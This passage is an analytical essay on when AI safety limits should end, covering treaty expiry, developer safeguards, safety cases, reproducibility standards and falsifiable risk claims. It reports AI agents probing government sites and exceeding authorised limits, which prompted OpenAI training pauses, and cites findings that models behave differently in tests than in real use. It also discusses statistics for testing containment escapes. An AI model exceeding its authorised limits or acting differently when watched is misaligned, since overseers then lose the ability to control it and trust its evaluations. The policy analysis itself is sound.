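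Finke recommends choosing the exit conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories still couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any country could also leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a data centre of the relevant kind, so the signatories could respond before an outsider overtook them.

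Letting the agreement expire by default puts the burden on those who want the limit to continue, as the American task force wanted for alerts. But a country that never liked the limit could block every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to run out. If the treaty instead lasted until everyone agreed to end it, a single country could keep it going after the danger had passed. Either default gives somebody a veto, and which veto is worse depends on how dangerous AI is, which the signatories disagree about.

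### When developers' safeguards end

AI developers' own frameworks are much clearer about when to add safeguards than when to remove them. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve frameworks, and their main findings cover how companies look for dangers, respond to them and supervise the people responsible, but not the conditions for ending a safeguard. Anthropic said it might return Claude Opus 4 to a lower level of protection. This is an exit option but not an exit condition, because the statement includes no criterion for when to do so.

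A definite exit condition would be unusual, given how the frameworks treat other big decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even about pausing development, and often don't say who makes the final decision. California law may encourage this vagueness. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little.

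OpenAI twice had to decide when to end a precautionary pause in training in the summer and autumn of 2026. It had paused each time after events disproved its belief that it had contained its AI agents well enough. In August it stopped one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

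The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would suspend training and testing of its most capable models, and any other work in which those models use software tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, has since reported that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI does not seem to have announced by early October that it had resumed training.

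"When we are confident" is an exit condition of a sort, but only OpenAI can tell whether it has been met. Outsiders could check a condition based on tests, such as a set number of attempts by agents to escape the new containment, all of which must fail. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts in a row would put the 95% upper bound on the escape rate at 3/300, or 1% per attempt. At that rate, a company that runs agents 10,000 times a day could still see 100 escapes daily. To lower the bound to one a day, it would need 30,000 failed attempts in a row. Even then, the bound would apply only if the agents tried as hard to escape in the test as they would elsewhere.

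### Safety cases

Another approach is to ask the developer to show that its safeguards are enough, instead of asking whether each one is needed. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack on a defended network". The evidence includes material such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by dividing the claim into smaller ones.

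The main claim in a safety case is that the safeguards are sufficient, so a failure can refute it. If somebody uses the model to break into a defended network, the claim is false, and investigators can check the supporting claims to find the one that was wrong. For example, the developer may have underestimated the model's skill, or its classifiers may have missed the request.

A safety case can also help people remove a measure. Each safeguard should have a place in the argument, so a developer can cross one out and see whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the developer can propose a new case claiming that the remaining safeguards suffice, and let testers try to break them. Nobody has to prove that the crossed-out safeguard was useless. A cautious regulator might still object that it was a back-up, but would have to say which of the other safeguards could fail and how.

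Safety cases work less well for AI than for aircraft, as Lee and colleagues explain. Aircraft engineers design a system to a specification and can usually list the ways it might fail. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and some only after release. A business that builds a product on another company's model may also find that the model has changed without notice, so that the evidence in its safety case describes an earlier version. For this reason Lee and colleagues want developers to update their safety cases continually. Every claim of safety would then have an expiry date, which official catalogues of controls lack.

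The approach reaches its limit when safety cases become compulsory. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*) and proposed requiring developers to produce safety cases. A failure could refute the claims in an individual safety case, but the claim that a developer must have one is a necessity claim. If a company released powerful models for ten years without a safety case and nobody came to harm, supporters of the rule could say that the company had been lucky so far.

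This isn't a strong reason to reject the proposal. A single rule of this kind could replace a long list of compulsory safeguards, each with its own unfalsifiable justification, and leave developers free to drop the ones they don't need. Its supporters could also make a falsifiable prediction, for instance that among models of similar ability, those with independently reviewed safety cases will have fewer serious incidents over the next three years. Legislators could set the rule to expire after three years unless the prediction came true. They would need to exempt some developers for comparison, which few legislators would want to do for the most dangerous models.

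### No worse than what we have now

Many safety claims about AI are comparative because nobody knows how safe the alternative is in absolute terms. Lee and colleagues call these *marginal* claims and give them the form "no worse than baseline". One of their cases is a system that helps a government evaluate companies' bids for public contracts. Human officials do this work now and make mistakes, so the developer can claim that the system makes no more mistakes than they do, without defining a perfect decision.

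To test such a claim, someone has to state how much worse would still be acceptable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officials wrongly reject 5% of valid tenders, and that the government would tolerate a system that did so up to two percentage points more often. If the system is in fact exactly as good as the officials, the number of tenders needed in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that it is within the margin, with a 5% risk of wrongly approving a system right at the margin, is about

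n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

That number is practical. A developer could use the same method on a safeguard, by claiming that removing a certain classifier would increase how often a model gives harmful help by no more than a stated margin. The comparison would have to rule out any increase larger than that margin. Finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough, as in the trial of laboratory novices. Even a successful result would cover only the attacks in the test.

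A developer who compares each new version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If each version's error rate is two percentage points higher than the last, the rate rises from 5% to 25% over ten versions, even though every comparison was satisfactory. Comparing every version with the same fixed baseline avoids this drift. Lee and colleagues also point out that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines never received formal certification, so a system can be no worse than its baseline and still be bad.

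### Claims that outsiders can check

Other people need to be able to repeat a developer's tests if they are to find mistakes in its safety case before anyone is harmed. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that outsiders usually can't. They say that in most AI research, more important claims come with more disclosure, but that claims about the safety of leading models often come with less disclosure the more important they are. They call this an "evidential inversion".

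Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a statement that outside testers found no weapons uplift above a threshold. To assess it, a reader would need to know what the testers did and why the threshold was set where it was, and companies almost never publish either. Even for Claude Mythos Preview, which Vishwarupe and colleagues regard as unusually open, Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the main safety claims.

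They want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to sort such claims into three tiers. Authors would normally publish everything needed to repeat a test. If publishing it would help attackers, authors would show it to a confidential panel instead. If even that was too dangerous, they could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model was below a threshold or fit for release. The rule would apply equally to claims that a model had crossed a threshold, the kind that lead developers to add safeguards.

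Matching the strength of a claim to the evidence that others can check seems right, whatever the conclusion. The effect would be limited, though, because a conference controls only the papers submitted to it, and a company that didn't want to show its tests could make the same claim in its own announcement. Repeating a test also doesn't help if the test is misleading. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish between tests and real use, and behave differently in each.

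### Marc Andreessen's charge

Some critics, including the investor Marc Andreessen, think the whole case for limiting AI rests on claims that nothing could refute. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen called the position of those who fear that AI will destroy humanity unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that we were entering a danger zone. He said the main answer he got was that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen.

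He is right about some of these arguments. "Advanced AI will eventually escape human control" has no date, so no number of safe years can refute it. If someone uses it to argue that a particular limit on AI is necessary, the argument has the same defect as the bank's password rule.

One reply is that no number of safe years can verify the opposite claim either, such as Andreessen's argument that AI will not decide to kill us because it isn't alive and has no goals. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superhuman AI, argues, like Bostrom, that we get no second chance with existential risks. That is a reason not to wait for a catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that any particular measure would prevent one.

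A more useful reply is that people can test some parts of these arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and causes, and seldom over current facts.

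Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block persuasive messages from hostile AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. Researchers could test this with existing models. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Open models trail closed ones by several months, which supports his view about speed but also means that dangerous abilities spread quickly.

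Yampolskiy's conclusion is harder to test, because he says nobody can guarantee safety permanently. But he also expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves. He or anyone who agrees with him could attach dates to these expectations, for example by predicting what models will be able to do without human help by the end of 2028. If the prediction failed, a catastrophe would still be possible eventually, but there would be less reason to expect it soon.

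Andreessen's question about the danger zone is therefore fair, and developers have partly answered it since 2023 by publishing capability thresholds. Claims that a model will reach a threshold by some date, or that a certain kind of incident will follow within six months of its release, can be proved wrong. But incident counts can be hard to interpret. Finke cites a database of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A higher count in 2026 could mean that AI had become more dangerous, that more people were using it, or that more people were reporting incidents. Anyone making a prediction about incidents should therefore give a rate, such as serious incidents per million users, and say who will count them.

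A limit that rests on a dated prediction can end if the prediction fails. If a limit's supporters think catastrophe will come eventually but can't say when, they can't learn from any observation when to lift it. They have to choose a review date on other grounds, as Finke does with five years.
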